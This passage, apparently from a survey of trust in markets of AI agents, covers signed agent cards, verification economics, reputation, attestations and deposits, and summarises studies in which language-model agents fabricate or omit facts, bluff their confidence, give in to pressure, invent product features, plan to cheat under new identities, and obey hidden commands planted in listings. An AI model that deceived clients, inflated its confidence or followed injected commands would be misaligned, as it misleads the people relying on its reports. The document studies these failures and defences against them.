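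The signer chooses that address, so an impostor can supply its own key and pass the mathematical check. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* (2026) therefore advises clients to decide in advance which signers they accept and what to do when someone withdraws a key.

Signatures are optional, and the specification recommends that clients verify a signature when a card has one. Someone who can alter a signed card in transit could also delete its signature, and a client that checks only the signatures it finds would accept the altered card. To prevent this, the client has to know which publishers always sign their cards and reject unsigned cards under their names.

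Suppose a card passes all these checks, the client knows that the key belongs to a legal software company, and the card lists the skill "summarises indemnification clauses". The client has strong evidence that the company made this claim, but no more evidence than before that its agent can do the work. Service A could also sign a card that offers GPT-5, and the signature would be valid whichever model answered. To learn whether either claim is true, the client needs to run a test or rely on a third party's report of one.

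A signature can still discourage lying, because the company can't easily deny having published the card. A client that receives a wrong summary can show others exactly what the company promised. This deters only companies that would lose something if they were exposed.

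## Deciding which claims to check

A provider's listing can contain more claims than a client has the time or money to test. The client has to choose which ones to check, and decide what to infer from the rest and from anything the provider left out.

### What one check is worth

As before, let p be the probability that a claim is true, G the gain from acting on it if it is true, and L the loss if it is false. If a check always reveals the truth, a client that buys it acts only on true claims and gains pG on average. Without the check, the client can ignore the claim and gain nothing, or act on it and gain pG − (1 − p)L on average. The check is worth the difference between pG and the better of these two options:

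$$V=pG-\max\{0,\ pG-(1-p)L\}=\min\{pG,\ (1-p)L\}$$

If G = 1 and L = 4, a client without a check should act on a claim only if it is more than 80% sure the claim is true. At p = 0.7 it would ignore the claim. The check is worth 0.7 because it lets the client use the claim when it is true. At p = 0.9 the client would act anyway, so the check is worth only 0.4, the average loss it prevents. If the price is 0.5, the client should buy the check at p = 0.7 but not at p = 0.9.

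Checking is most valuable, at 0.8, when the client is exactly 80% sure and so has no reason to prefer either option. A client that can make only one check therefore shouldn't automatically use it on the claim it doubts most. Checking a claim that has a 10% chance of being true is worth only 0.1.

Checking a claim can save much more work than it takes if the result stays valid. Verifying that a tool is read-only saves one confirmation prompt if the agent uses the tool once, and 500 if it uses the tool 500 times, provided the tool doesn't change in the meantime.

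Real checks make mistakes, and some senders can tell when a client is checking them. In the table, the noisy check passes 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. The last column is for a check that is perfect except that a bad sender recognises it half the time and then behaves well.

| Client's belief before the check | Value of a perfect check | Value of a noisy check | Value if bad senders recognise it half the time |
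|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 98% | 0.08 | 0 | 0.04 |

The noisy check is useless when the client starts out so confident or so doubtful that the result can't change its decision. A client that starts out 98% sure is still 86% sure after a failed check, which is enough for it to act anyway. A client that starts out 40% sure is only 75% sure after a passed check, which isn't enough for it to act.

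Recognition by bad senders can reduce a check's value even more than noise can. At a starting belief of 70%, a check is useless once bad senders recognise it more than about 58% of the time. A reseller that forwards test questions to the genuine model exploits this weakness.

### When silence is bad news

A sender can avoid failing a check by leaving out the awkward fact. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains why this may not help. In its example, a seller has boxes that hold up to 100 apples. He knows how many are in each box and can't lie about it, but may say as little as he likes. If he promises at least six apples, buyers should infer exactly six, since with seven he would have promised seven. If he says nothing, they should infer that the box is empty.

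The seller with the best product gains by proving its quality. That lowers the average quality among sellers who stay silent, so the next best seller also gains by proving quality, and so on down to the worst. Economists call this unraveling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal data but not falsify it. If proof is free and the buyer can detect any withholding, the buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything.

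Unraveling stops if a silent sender might have nothing to show. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) used this idea to explain why company managers can withhold bad news. Investors don't know whether there is any news.

A small model shows how much room this leaves. Let agents' success rates be spread evenly from 0 to 1, and let a share u of providers never have measured theirs. The others can prove their rate or stay silent, and every provider wants clients to think its rate is as high as possible. If clients estimate a silent provider's rate at t, providers with a measured rate above t will disclose it and the rest won't. For the estimate to be correct, t must equal the average rate among silent providers:

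$$t=\frac{u\cdot\frac{1}{2}+(1-u)\,t\cdot\frac{t}{2}}{u+(1-u)\,t},\quad\text{which gives}\quad t=\frac{\sqrt{u}}{1+\sqrt{u}}.$$

If a quarter of providers have no measurement, t is one third. Half of the silent providers are then hiding a bad result and the other half have no result to report, and clients can't tell them apart. Even if only 1% of all providers have no measurement, those with success rates below 9% can hide among them.

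According to Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, a firm withholds less when investors are more likely to know whether it has information. A registry could therefore reduce withholding by listing which tests each provider has run, even if it didn't publish the results.

People are less suspicious of silence than they should be under the theory. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of the silence.

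### A game with a limited number of checks

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) introduces a game called MixTalk. It covers the cases between pure cheap talk, where the receiver can check nothing, and Grossman's market, where the receiver can rely on every statement.

One language model, the sender, sees 12 or 24 facts, each scored from 0 to 4. It can report any of the scores, truthfully or falsely, and add a short persuasive note. A second model, the receiver, has tools for checking half of the facts, but some of the tools are unreliable. It can make only two to four checks when there are 12 facts and three to eight when there are 24. It then estimates the score of every fact, including those the sender left out. Both models know each other's goals, which scores tend to go together, and what each check costs.

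| Setting | Sender and receiver | A fact the receiver can check | A fact it cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Applicant's assistant and CV screener | Coding test score | Teamwork |
| Medical insurance | Claimant and claims screener | Completeness of clinical records | Medical necessity |
| Used cars | Seller and buyer | Completeness of service records | Ride comfort |

The three settings change only the names of the facts and the story around them, so the game can't show whether hiring is more open to deception than car sales. The models' rankings differed little between settings.

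For some facts, both the sender and the receiver want the receiver's estimate to be right. For the others, the sender wants the estimate to be as high as possible, whatever the truth. The sender's score is a weighted average over the facts, minus a penalty for each value it states. The receiver's score is its accuracy minus a penalty for its checks.

If a fully reliable check contradicts any stated value, the sender loses its whole reward for that round, and the charge for its claims is still deducted. This makes small lies not worth the risk. When an honest message would earn 0.50 and a lie 0.55, lying is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below about 9%. A receiver with three reliable checks for six claims could choose which to check at random, giving each claim a 50% chance of being checked.

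The receiver also gets a full accuracy score when it catches a lie, even on facts it has misjudged. Catching a lie doesn't make real clients fully accurate. For example, an insurer that finds one false entry in a claim doesn't learn the truth about the others.

### Good persuaders and careful spenders

Mahmud and colleagues paired five models in every combination, for 90 rounds per pair. These are the results of the small game:

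| Model | Score as sender | Score as receiver | Accuracy as receiver | Spent on checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | −0.20 | 0.83 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.33 |

Kimi was the best sender and a weak receiver, while Gemini was the worst sender and the second-best receiver. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that skill in the two roles is "largely inverse". This fits four of the five models, but GPT-4.1-mini did badly in both roles, and a sample of five is too small to establish a rule.

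All five receivers had nearly the same accuracy, and the weak ones scored lower mainly because they bought too many checks. GPT-4.1-mini spent almost four times as much on checks as GPT-5-mini and was no more accurate, despite the bonus for catching lies. In the large game, accuracy again varied little, from 0.75 to 0.77, while spending ranged from 0.20 to 0.74.

The senders could mislead by misstating a checkable fact (fabrication), exaggerating an uncheckable one, or omitting a fact. In the small game, Kimi and Grok omitted little but fabricated and exaggerated a lot. Gemini omitted facts carrying about half of the weight in its score and barely tried to justify itself. GPT-4.1-mini also omitted about half but never stated a false value.

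With 24 facts, every sender omitted at least half of them by weight. Kimi fabricated as much as before, but receivers caught it more often, so it lost first place to Grok. Mahmud and colleagues report that Grok fabricated about as much as Kimi but receivers caught it far less often.

A rerun of the game with Grok as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver was designed to isolate the effect of checking. Without any checks or a charge for making claims, Grok fabricated and exaggerated much more. When the receiver saw the true value of every fact the sender mentioned, Grok almost stopped fabricating and began omitting unfavourable facts. The receiver was still most accurate in this version and least accurate without checks, so stronger checks helped despite the omissions.

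Receivers handled omissions poorly. In the large game, Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini assumed omitted facts had almost exactly the values they would have expected before reading the message. Some leniency is reasonable, because stating a fact has a downside for the sender, who may leave it out without meaning to mislead. But if a receiver never lowers its estimate when a fact is missing, the sender can safely hide bad news by omitting it.

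### A playbook for receivers

Mahmud and colleagues also tried to teach a receiver from the tournament's records. For each round, they found which of the five receivers scored highest against the same message, and kept only the rounds in which the sender also did well. They worked out how often these winners checked each kind of claim and how much they spent, then put these figures into Grok's prompt with a spending cap 25% above the winners' average.

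Grok's score as a receiver rose by 0.8% in the small game and 6.5% in the large one. Against the sender that gave it the most trouble, its gap to the best receiver in each round shrank by 5% in the small game and 24% in the large one. Most of the improvement came from buying fewer checks, with no loss of accuracy.

The test replayed the senders' original messages, so no sender could adapt to the new policy. In a real market, a sender that learned which claims receivers usually check could tell the truth about those and lie about the rest. A receiver can prevent this by choosing some of its checks at random, including some that don't seem worthwhile.

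### Do models discount an interested speaker?

When checking a claim isn't practical, the receiver has to judge it by who is making it. Psychologists call this vigilance. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested language models for it in three experiments, though those models are now old.

In the simplest experiment, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in a noisy picture. They then saw a number from another player, which was either deliberate advice or an answer they had secretly observed. Both models moved their estimates less towards advice than towards secretly observed answers, as people do, and trusted the other player more when they shared a reward with that player.

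The next experiment varied the speaker's motive. Someone between a stranger and a romantic partner recommended a financial product, a home or a medical treatment, and stood to earn a known commission. Wu and colleagues compared the models with a rational listener, who assumes that the speaker is trying to increase

$$\lambda R_L+(1-\lambda)R_S,$$

where $R_L$ is the listener's reward, $R_S$ is the speaker's, and λ runs from 0 for a selfish speaker to 1 for an altruistic one. The listener uses λ and the commission to work out how much the recommendation reveals. The answers of GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.91 with this ideal. Reasoning models did worse, at about 0.7 for o1 and o3-mini and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1.

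The agreement nearly vanished with real advertising. Three models read transcripts of 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed, and rated the product, the channel's trustworthiness and how much the channel gained from the deal. The correlations between their ratings and the rational listener's ranged from about zero to 0.19. Adding an instruction to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlations only to between 0.03 and 0.31.

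These correlations measure whether a model's opinion of the product follows from its own opinion of the speaker. A low correlation suggests that a model can know a speaker's motive without using that knowledge. It doesn't prove that the model was gullible, since the model may have used other information in the advertisement.

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra. In 24 tasks, six models had to find a safe download among malicious websites, pick the best deal without falling for a scam, or choose the code change that fixed a security hole. GPT-5 played an adviser that had the right answer and instructions either to help or to mislead.

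The models could often tell that a suggestion was bad but followed it anyway. Without advice, they solved about 71% of the tasks. Good advice raised this to 91%, and bad advice lowered it to about 31%. But when asked to rate the suggested actions from −1 to 1, the models gave bad suggestions −0.47 on average and good ones 0.54.

### The opposite error

An agent can also protect itself from liars by believing nobody. Robinson and colleagues tested two remedies, and both made agents somewhat more distrustful of advice in general. One was a warning in the prompt that the advice might be manipulative. The other was a "vigilance harness", which used separate queries to extract the suggested action, rate it without seeing the adviser's arguments, and choose an action independently. A formula then determined whether the agent followed the adviser.

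| | Success with bad advice | Success with good advice |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% |
| Harness | 67% | 74% |

With the harness, the models did about as well as they had alone, whichever adviser they had. The harness protected them mostly by discarding advice. Its formula starts from even odds that the adviser is useful and adjusts only partly to new evidence. An agent that solves 70% of such tasks alone will drop its own choice for a new adviser's first suggestion only if it rates that suggestion above about 0.89. Most good advice falls below that threshold, and the shopping and code tasks allowed only one decision, so the adviser had no time to earn trust.

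If all failures are equally harmful, the harness is worth using only when more than about 32% of advisers are malicious, and the warning only when more than about 46% are. Both thresholds are lower if bad advice does more harm than a missed opportunity, for example when it leads an agent to install a virus.

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, measured both errors in seven models. A simulated user disputed the model's answer, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly, using the same kinds of pressure each time. Let H be the share of disputes in which the model gave way to a user who was right, and F the share in which it gave way to one who was wrong. The researchers scored discrimination as

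$$d'=z(H)-z(F),$$

where z converts a share into a distance on the bell curve. A model that gives way equally often in both cases scores zero, whether it always gives in or never does.

Two versions of GPT-6 Luna did best, scoring 1.5 to 1.8 and giving in to a wrong user at most 25% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three small Ministral models scored below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B gave in to the user in 96 to 100% of disputes, whether or not the user was right. More forceful wording had little effect on most models, but citing a textbook, which the models couldn't consult, made five of the seven more likely to give in and four worse at telling right users from wrong ones.

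Basta and colleagues then told three of the models to change an answer only if the new one held up on re-examination. When the user claimed to be an authority, this instruction reduced how often Llama gave in to wrong users from 97% to 11%, but it also reduced how often Llama accepted correct users' answers from 99% to 38%. On those figures, the instruction improves Llama's decisions only if users are right in fewer than about 58% of disputes. Across all kinds of pressure, only Llama got better at distinguishing right users from wrong ones, while GPT-6 Luna mostly became less likely to change its answer, whether the user was right or wrong.

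In a second study, the same models worked as customer-support agents who could change an account's email address only after the system had confirmed the customer's identity. Ministral 8B refused half of the confirmed customers. Ministral 3B sometimes made the change without confirmation, usually for customers who claimed authority. The other five models never did, however hard the customer pressed. One of them was Llama, which had earlier given up nearly every correct answer under pressure. Here it could rely on the system's report instead of the customer's word.

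## Markets of agents: reputation, attestation and the price of a new name

When a client checks a provider's claims by itself, it pays for the check and other clients learn nothing from the result. Clients that deal with the same providers could instead share ratings or rely on a third party that tests agents for everyone. Mittal argues that without such arrangements, agent markets will become what the economist George Akerlof called a "market for lemons" in a 1970 paper, using the American slang for a bad used car.

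### Why careful providers earn nothing extra

In Akerlof's model, buyers cannot tell good used cars from bad ones, so they offer the price of an average car. At that price, the owners of the best cars would rather keep them. When those owners leave the market, the average quality falls, so buyers offer less and more owners leave.

In Mittal's version, a client sees that an agent lists a skill but not how often the agent performs it correctly. The client therefore offers every agent that lists the skill the same fee, based on their average success rate. A provider that pays for a better model and careful testing earns no more than one that doesn't, so it stops paying for them or leaves the market. The average success rate then falls, and so does the fee.

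Suppose agents' success rates range evenly from 50% to 100%, and a correct answer is worth $10 to a client. A client that can't tell the agents apart will pay up to $7.50 a job. Each agent also has old customers who know its quality and pay $9 times its success rate. An agent that is right 90% of the time can earn $8.10 a job from them, so it leaves the open market, as does every other agent above 83%. The average among the rest is 67%, so the fee drops to $6.67 and agents above 74% leave too. This stops when only agents below 62.5% remain, at a fee of about $5.63. Three quarters of the agents have left, although clients who knew their quality would have paid them more than their old customers do.

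Good providers sometimes stay. If the old customers paid only $7 times the success rate, even a perfect agent would earn just $7 from them, so it would stay for the $7.50. But providers would still gain nothing by improving. When Mittal lets providers pay to become reliable, none of them does, because clients cannot see the improvement.

The argument assumes that providers make whatever claims are profitable and that clients never learn from experience. Most seller models in the Toolflation market didn't inflate their claims, so the decline may be slower in practice.

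### Honest overconfidence

A market can decline in the same way even when no agent lies. An agent that gives "confident-wrong" answers believes its own claims, but a client can't tell it from a careful agent and pays both the same. Penalties don't deter honest mistakes, but test tasks can still expose such mistakes because they measure what the agent does, not what it believes.

Taking a vote among several agents helps less than it seems to. If three agents are each right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. But agents with similar training data and prompts tend to fail on the same inputs. If the three always fail together, the majority is right only 85% of the time. Mittal points out that standard methods for coping with faulty computers rely on independent failures, so they are poorly suited to agents.

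Errors also build up when agents delegate to one another. As in the earlier example, a chain of three agents that are each right 85% of the time is right about 61% of the time if their errors are independent. If a check after each step catches half the errors and someone corrects them, each step becomes 92.5% reliable and the chain about 79%. If the errors are not independent, the unchecked chain could be right from 55% of the time, if no two agents fail on the same job, to 85%, if they always fail together.

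A provider may also replace the model behind its agent without telling anyone, so earlier test results may no longer apply. Suppose the change cuts an agent's success rate from 95% to 70%. A client that sends ten fresh test tasks and raises an alarm at two or more errors will detect the change about 85% of the time. It will raise a false alarm about 9% of the time when nothing has changed.

### Graded claims and attestations

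Mittal proposes a "Trust Layer", software that would sit between clients and protocols such as MCP and A2A. An agent would list each skill along with how well it performs it. For example, it might state that it summarises indemnification clauses correctly about 91% of the time on a named benchmark, but does worse on texts longer than about 8,000 tokens. It would also state its software version, such as 3.2, and how long the claim is valid, such as 30 days. The agent could invent the 91%, so it would have to cite evidence that others can reproduce. Clients could add their own test tasks, consult attestations (signed statements by third parties that have tested the agent) and share records of past work. Providers could also put down deposits. If an agent reported a new version, its old evidence would expire.

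Let g be what a weak provider gains by passing for a good one, and c the extra cost of doing so. Mittal proves that, as in Spence's condition, good and weak providers can separate when c is greater than g, provided that good providers can prove themselves at low cost.

A small simulation illustrates the proof. In it, reliable providers are right 92% of the time and unreliable ones 55%. When clients believe every listing, almost no providers invest in reliability after a few rounds. When c is 1.5 times g, 58% of providers invest and clients get right answers nearly 92% of the time. But the simulation contains no language models, and Mittal chose all the success rates and costs. The paper doesn't measure real agents, so it doesn't establish whether c exceeds g in any actual market.

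An attestation deters weak providers from passing for good ones only if its extra cost to them exceeds what they gain over all the jobs it covers. Suppose a weak provider earns an extra $2 a job by passing for a good one, and has to spend $50 more than a good provider to get an attestation that lasts 30 days. With ten jobs in that time it loses $30 by cheating, but with 100 jobs it gains $150. Attestations for busy providers therefore have to be harder to get or expire sooner.

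The client also needs a reason to believe the attester. Suppose an attester approves 95% of good agents and 10% of bad ones. If a client is 70% confident that an agent is good, the attester's approval raises that confidence to about 96%. If bad providers bribe the attester until it approves half of the bad agents, its approval raises the client's confidence only to about 82%.

Mittal's main answer is for attesters to publish their tests and signed records of the results, so that anyone can repeat a test and expose an invented result. Attesters could also put down deposits, and clients could compare an attester's predictions with their own experience. A client that trusts no attester can still run its own tests.

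These safeguards have gaps, some of which Mittal acknowledges. An attester can report real results from a test chosen to favour its customer. It can also profit from collusion until clients have seen enough results to notice. If the attester publishes the test, providers can prepare for the questions. It could keep them secret until after the test, but would then need new ones each time. A client that can't tell a wrong contract summary from a right one can't use its own experience to judge the attester.

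### What a good name is worth

Reputation gives a provider something to lose. Suppose a provider earns a profit of v in each round of honest work, and clients never hire it again once they catch it cheating. Let d, the discount factor, be what a dollar in the next round is worth to the provider now, taking into account the chance that there will be no next round. The future profit it would lose is

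$$dv+d^2v+d^3v+\dots=\frac{dv}{1-d}.$$

A provider that is sure to be found out won't cheat if its one-time gain g is less than what it would lose by ruining its good name. If v is $1 and d is 0.9, that loss is $9. If d is 0.5, the loss is only $1.

Clients also have to notice the cheating. If they catch only one cheat in ten, the expected loss at d = 0.9 falls from $9 to 90 cents. A provider that plans to leave the market after this round loses nothing. A provider can also earn good ratings with an expensive model, switch to a cheap one until clients notice, and then switch back. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) calls this strategy "oscillation" and lists it among the standard attacks on reputation systems.

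### The price of a new name

The $9 penalty disappears if a cheat can return under a new name and clients treat newcomers as well as established providers. Reputation then matters only if newcomers are worse off. Suppose a newcomer earns D less than an established provider in its first round. A cheat that changes its name loses dD, so cheating is unprofitable if the gain from it, g, is less than dD. With d at 0.9, D must be more than about $5.56 to deter cheating that gains $5. Honest newcomers also earn D less, because clients can't tell them from returning cheats.

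Friedman and Resnick (2001) showed in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that this loss is unavoidable when names are free. In their game, random pairs of players meet each round. Both get 1 if they cooperate and nothing if they both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other loses 1. Some players leave after each round and new ones replace them.

If nobody can change names, players can sustain nearly full cooperation by punishing whoever cheated in the previous round. If players can change names freely, cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players, who sometimes cheat them. Having everyone stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheats would fail in a large group, because somebody cheats by mistake in almost every round. Friedman and Resnick proved that in large groups with occasional mistakes, no other equilibrium does much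 better than dues. If 10% of the players are new in each round, the dues waste about 5% of the possible gains from cooperation.

Newcomers on eBay faced milder penalties. New sellers had to accept lower prices, and new buyers might have to wait for their goods until a cheque cleared. Feldman and colleagues later found that a network should penalise newcomers only when turnover is high (cited in *Avoiding Whitewashing in Unstructured Peer-to-Peer Resource Sharing Network*, 2013).

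An entry fee could replace the dues and would waste less, since somebody receives the money. But a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may keep out poor newcomers. Friedman and Resnick preferred a type of name that each person can get only once per market. An intermediary checks who the applicant is and signs the new name without seeing it, like signing the outside of a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The person stays anonymous but can't replace a ruined name with another of the same kind.

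For software agents, these names would have to belong to the people or companies behind them, and the intermediary would have to notice when one owner applies through several companies.

### Exaggerated confidence

An agent can also use its reputation to hide false claims about individual tasks. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) studied an agent that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task, whether or not it succeeds. For each task, the agent knows whether it will probably succeed and reports high or low confidence. The user then either delegates the task or does it herself, and sees how well the agent does only if she delegates.

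Honest reporting is provably not an equilibrium in the two-round game. If the user believed that every confident report was honest, she would blame failures on bad luck, so bluffing would never harm the agent's reputation and the agent would bluff. For some reputations, the agent bluffs more often as the user's trust rises, because a trusted agent can survive more failures.

Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's place and gave the model its true chance of success. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. Because the model had been given the odds, these reports were not honest mistakes.

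On real mathematics questions, the model had to judge its own chances, so honest overconfidence and bluffing could both inflate the confidence it reported. Asked directly, it reported an average confidence of 82% and was right 73% of the time. In the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 10 percentage points to 19. Confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. When the model reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% in it.

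Arghal and colleagues calculated that a trusting user would lose 68% of the possible gains from delegation if the agent bluffed at the rate they measured in the first experiment. A user who knew how the agent bluffed could recover less than a third of this loss, because most of it comes from information that bluffing removes from the reports. The measurements come from one model, and other models may bluff less.

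### A marketplace where agents can talk

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft built a simulated market in which agents acted for both customers and businesses. In its larger version, 100 customers' agents looked for restaurants or building contractors among 300 businesses, each with its own agent. A customer might want certain dishes and live music, and an order that missed any requirement had no value to them. The agents could search, exchange messages, make offers and pay.

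Talking helped because listings left out some of what customers needed to know. Using an ordinary search function, the leading models achieved more for their customers than a rule that picked the cheapest business with the right menu but ignored requirements such as live music. When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Longer lists of search results reduced the customers' total benefit, by 4% for GPT-4o and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4 when the list grew from three results to 100.

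The researchers also added false or manipulative text to some businesses' descriptions. Some included fake credentials, such as a mention in the Michelin Guide, or fake reviews claiming 50,000 satisfied customers. Others contained hidden commands to choose the business.

| Customer's agent | Fake credentials and reviews | Hidden commands |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
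| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | A forceful version won 1.6 of 3 payments among restaurants |
| GPT-4o | Some effect | Often won every payment |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | Clear effect | Often won every payment |

All of these models are now old. The tests also included no genuine credentials, so the resistant models may have recognised the fakes or may have ignored all credentials. A restaurant that really is in the Michelin Guide gains nothing by saying so to an agent that ignores all credentials.

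Every model also tended to accept the first offer it received, in 60 to 100% of cases. A business could therefore gain more by replying quickly than by improving its service, even when agents could learn about quality by asking. The market had no ratings and the agents didn't learn from earlier purchases, so a business that lied lost no future sales.

### Penalties based on complaints

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, added reputation to a market in which language models wrote product listings. Under competitive pressure, 63 to 80% of the features the sellers added were false, despite instructions to be honest. Buyer models usually chose a listing with invented features over an honest one for the same product.

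The platform in this market never learns which claims are true and sees only complaints, some of them mistaken. If it lowers a seller's rating for every complaint, honest sellers suffer too. Yang and colleagues instead set the penalty at

$$P=c(1+\lambda r)\max(0,\ D-\tau),$$

where D is the share of buyers who complain, τ is the share that the platform forgives, r is the seller's reputation from 0 to 1, and c and λ set the severity. They used a τ of about 7.5% and a λ of about 3.6, so the same excess complaints cost a top-rated seller 4.6 times as much as one with no reputation. The reason is that buyers may check a trusted seller's claims less and so complain less often, though the researchers assumed this effect and didn't measure it.

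Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a strong flat penalty. Dishonest sellers lost customers as their ratings fell, which protected buyers. But the penalty alone barely changed what the seller models wrote. They became more honest only when software also reminded them, after their rating had fallen, to reconsider their recent changes. With a lasting reminder, the share of false additions fell to 20% for Llama 3.3 70B and 16% for Gemma 3 27B. A real seller could leave the reminder out, and the rule also depends on buyers noticing false claims.

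### Deposits on top of ratings

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared a market with ratings alone to one where sellers could also back a claim with a deposit. GPT-4o played all the buyers and sellers. An honest seller made $4 on a high-quality product, and a dishonest one made $6 by selling a low-quality product as high-quality. Buyers saw the true quality after the purchase and could pay $1 to challenge a claim backed by a deposit. If the seller had lied, the challenge took $8 from them. With these amounts, lying about a claim backed by a deposit earns less on average than honesty if buyers challenge more than a quarter of the lies.

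| Average over five runs | Ratings only | Ratings and deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of falsely described products | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| All sales | 357 | 462 |
| Sellers' profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' net benefit | $776 | $1,485 |

When the researchers asked sellers in the ratings-only market about their plans, all of them said they planned to cheat near the end, when a bad rating could no longer hurt them, and 63% said they planned to return under a new identity. The questions may have suggested some of these plans. But human sellers behave similarly. Lei and colleagues cite a study of eBay in which negative feedback rose by 44% before sellers left the site.

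Deposits worked less well when messages warned sellers of a price war. False sales then averaged 8.0 with deposits and 9.8 without them, a difference too small to mean much in five runs. Buyers in this market always discovered the true quality, which an agent's clients often can't do.

### Ratings that cost less than a cent

ERC-8004, a standard for agent registries on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, has been in use since January 2026. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except its owner or operator can rate it. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected the records from three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

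| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Typical cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing the flagged reviewers' ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

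A single rating can badly distort an agent's average because the standard sets no sensible limits on rating values. One agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. Even with a limit of 100, one perfect rating would lift the typical rated agent above 90. On Base, such a rating costs about a quarter of a cent, while the typical agent there had received about 70 cents in payments.

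Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts were first funded from the same source. This method could also flag unrelated people who use the same exchange, so the true share of fakes may be lower. But many of the largest groups also gave long lists of agents the same scores and labels, which suggests automation. Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ones typically raised scores by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered them by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

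The researchers recommend using the median instead of the average, limiting each reviewer's influence and requiring proof of a real transaction. Each step helps, but none is enough alone. The agents in the sample had only two to seven ratings on average, so a few fake ratings could still determine the median. An agent's owner can produce a real transaction by paying the agent from another account, which costs little more than the transaction fee. The standard includes a registry for independent checks of agents' work, but Xiong and colleagues found none in operation on the three blockchains.

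*AgentValve* (2026) proposes a different defence, in which influence depends on how much trust honest agents extend. If honest agents together trust a group of accounts with $50, the group can't raise that limit by creating a thousand more accounts that vouch for one another. An honest newcomer with no links to trusted agents also starts with no credit, so it still has to earn trust.
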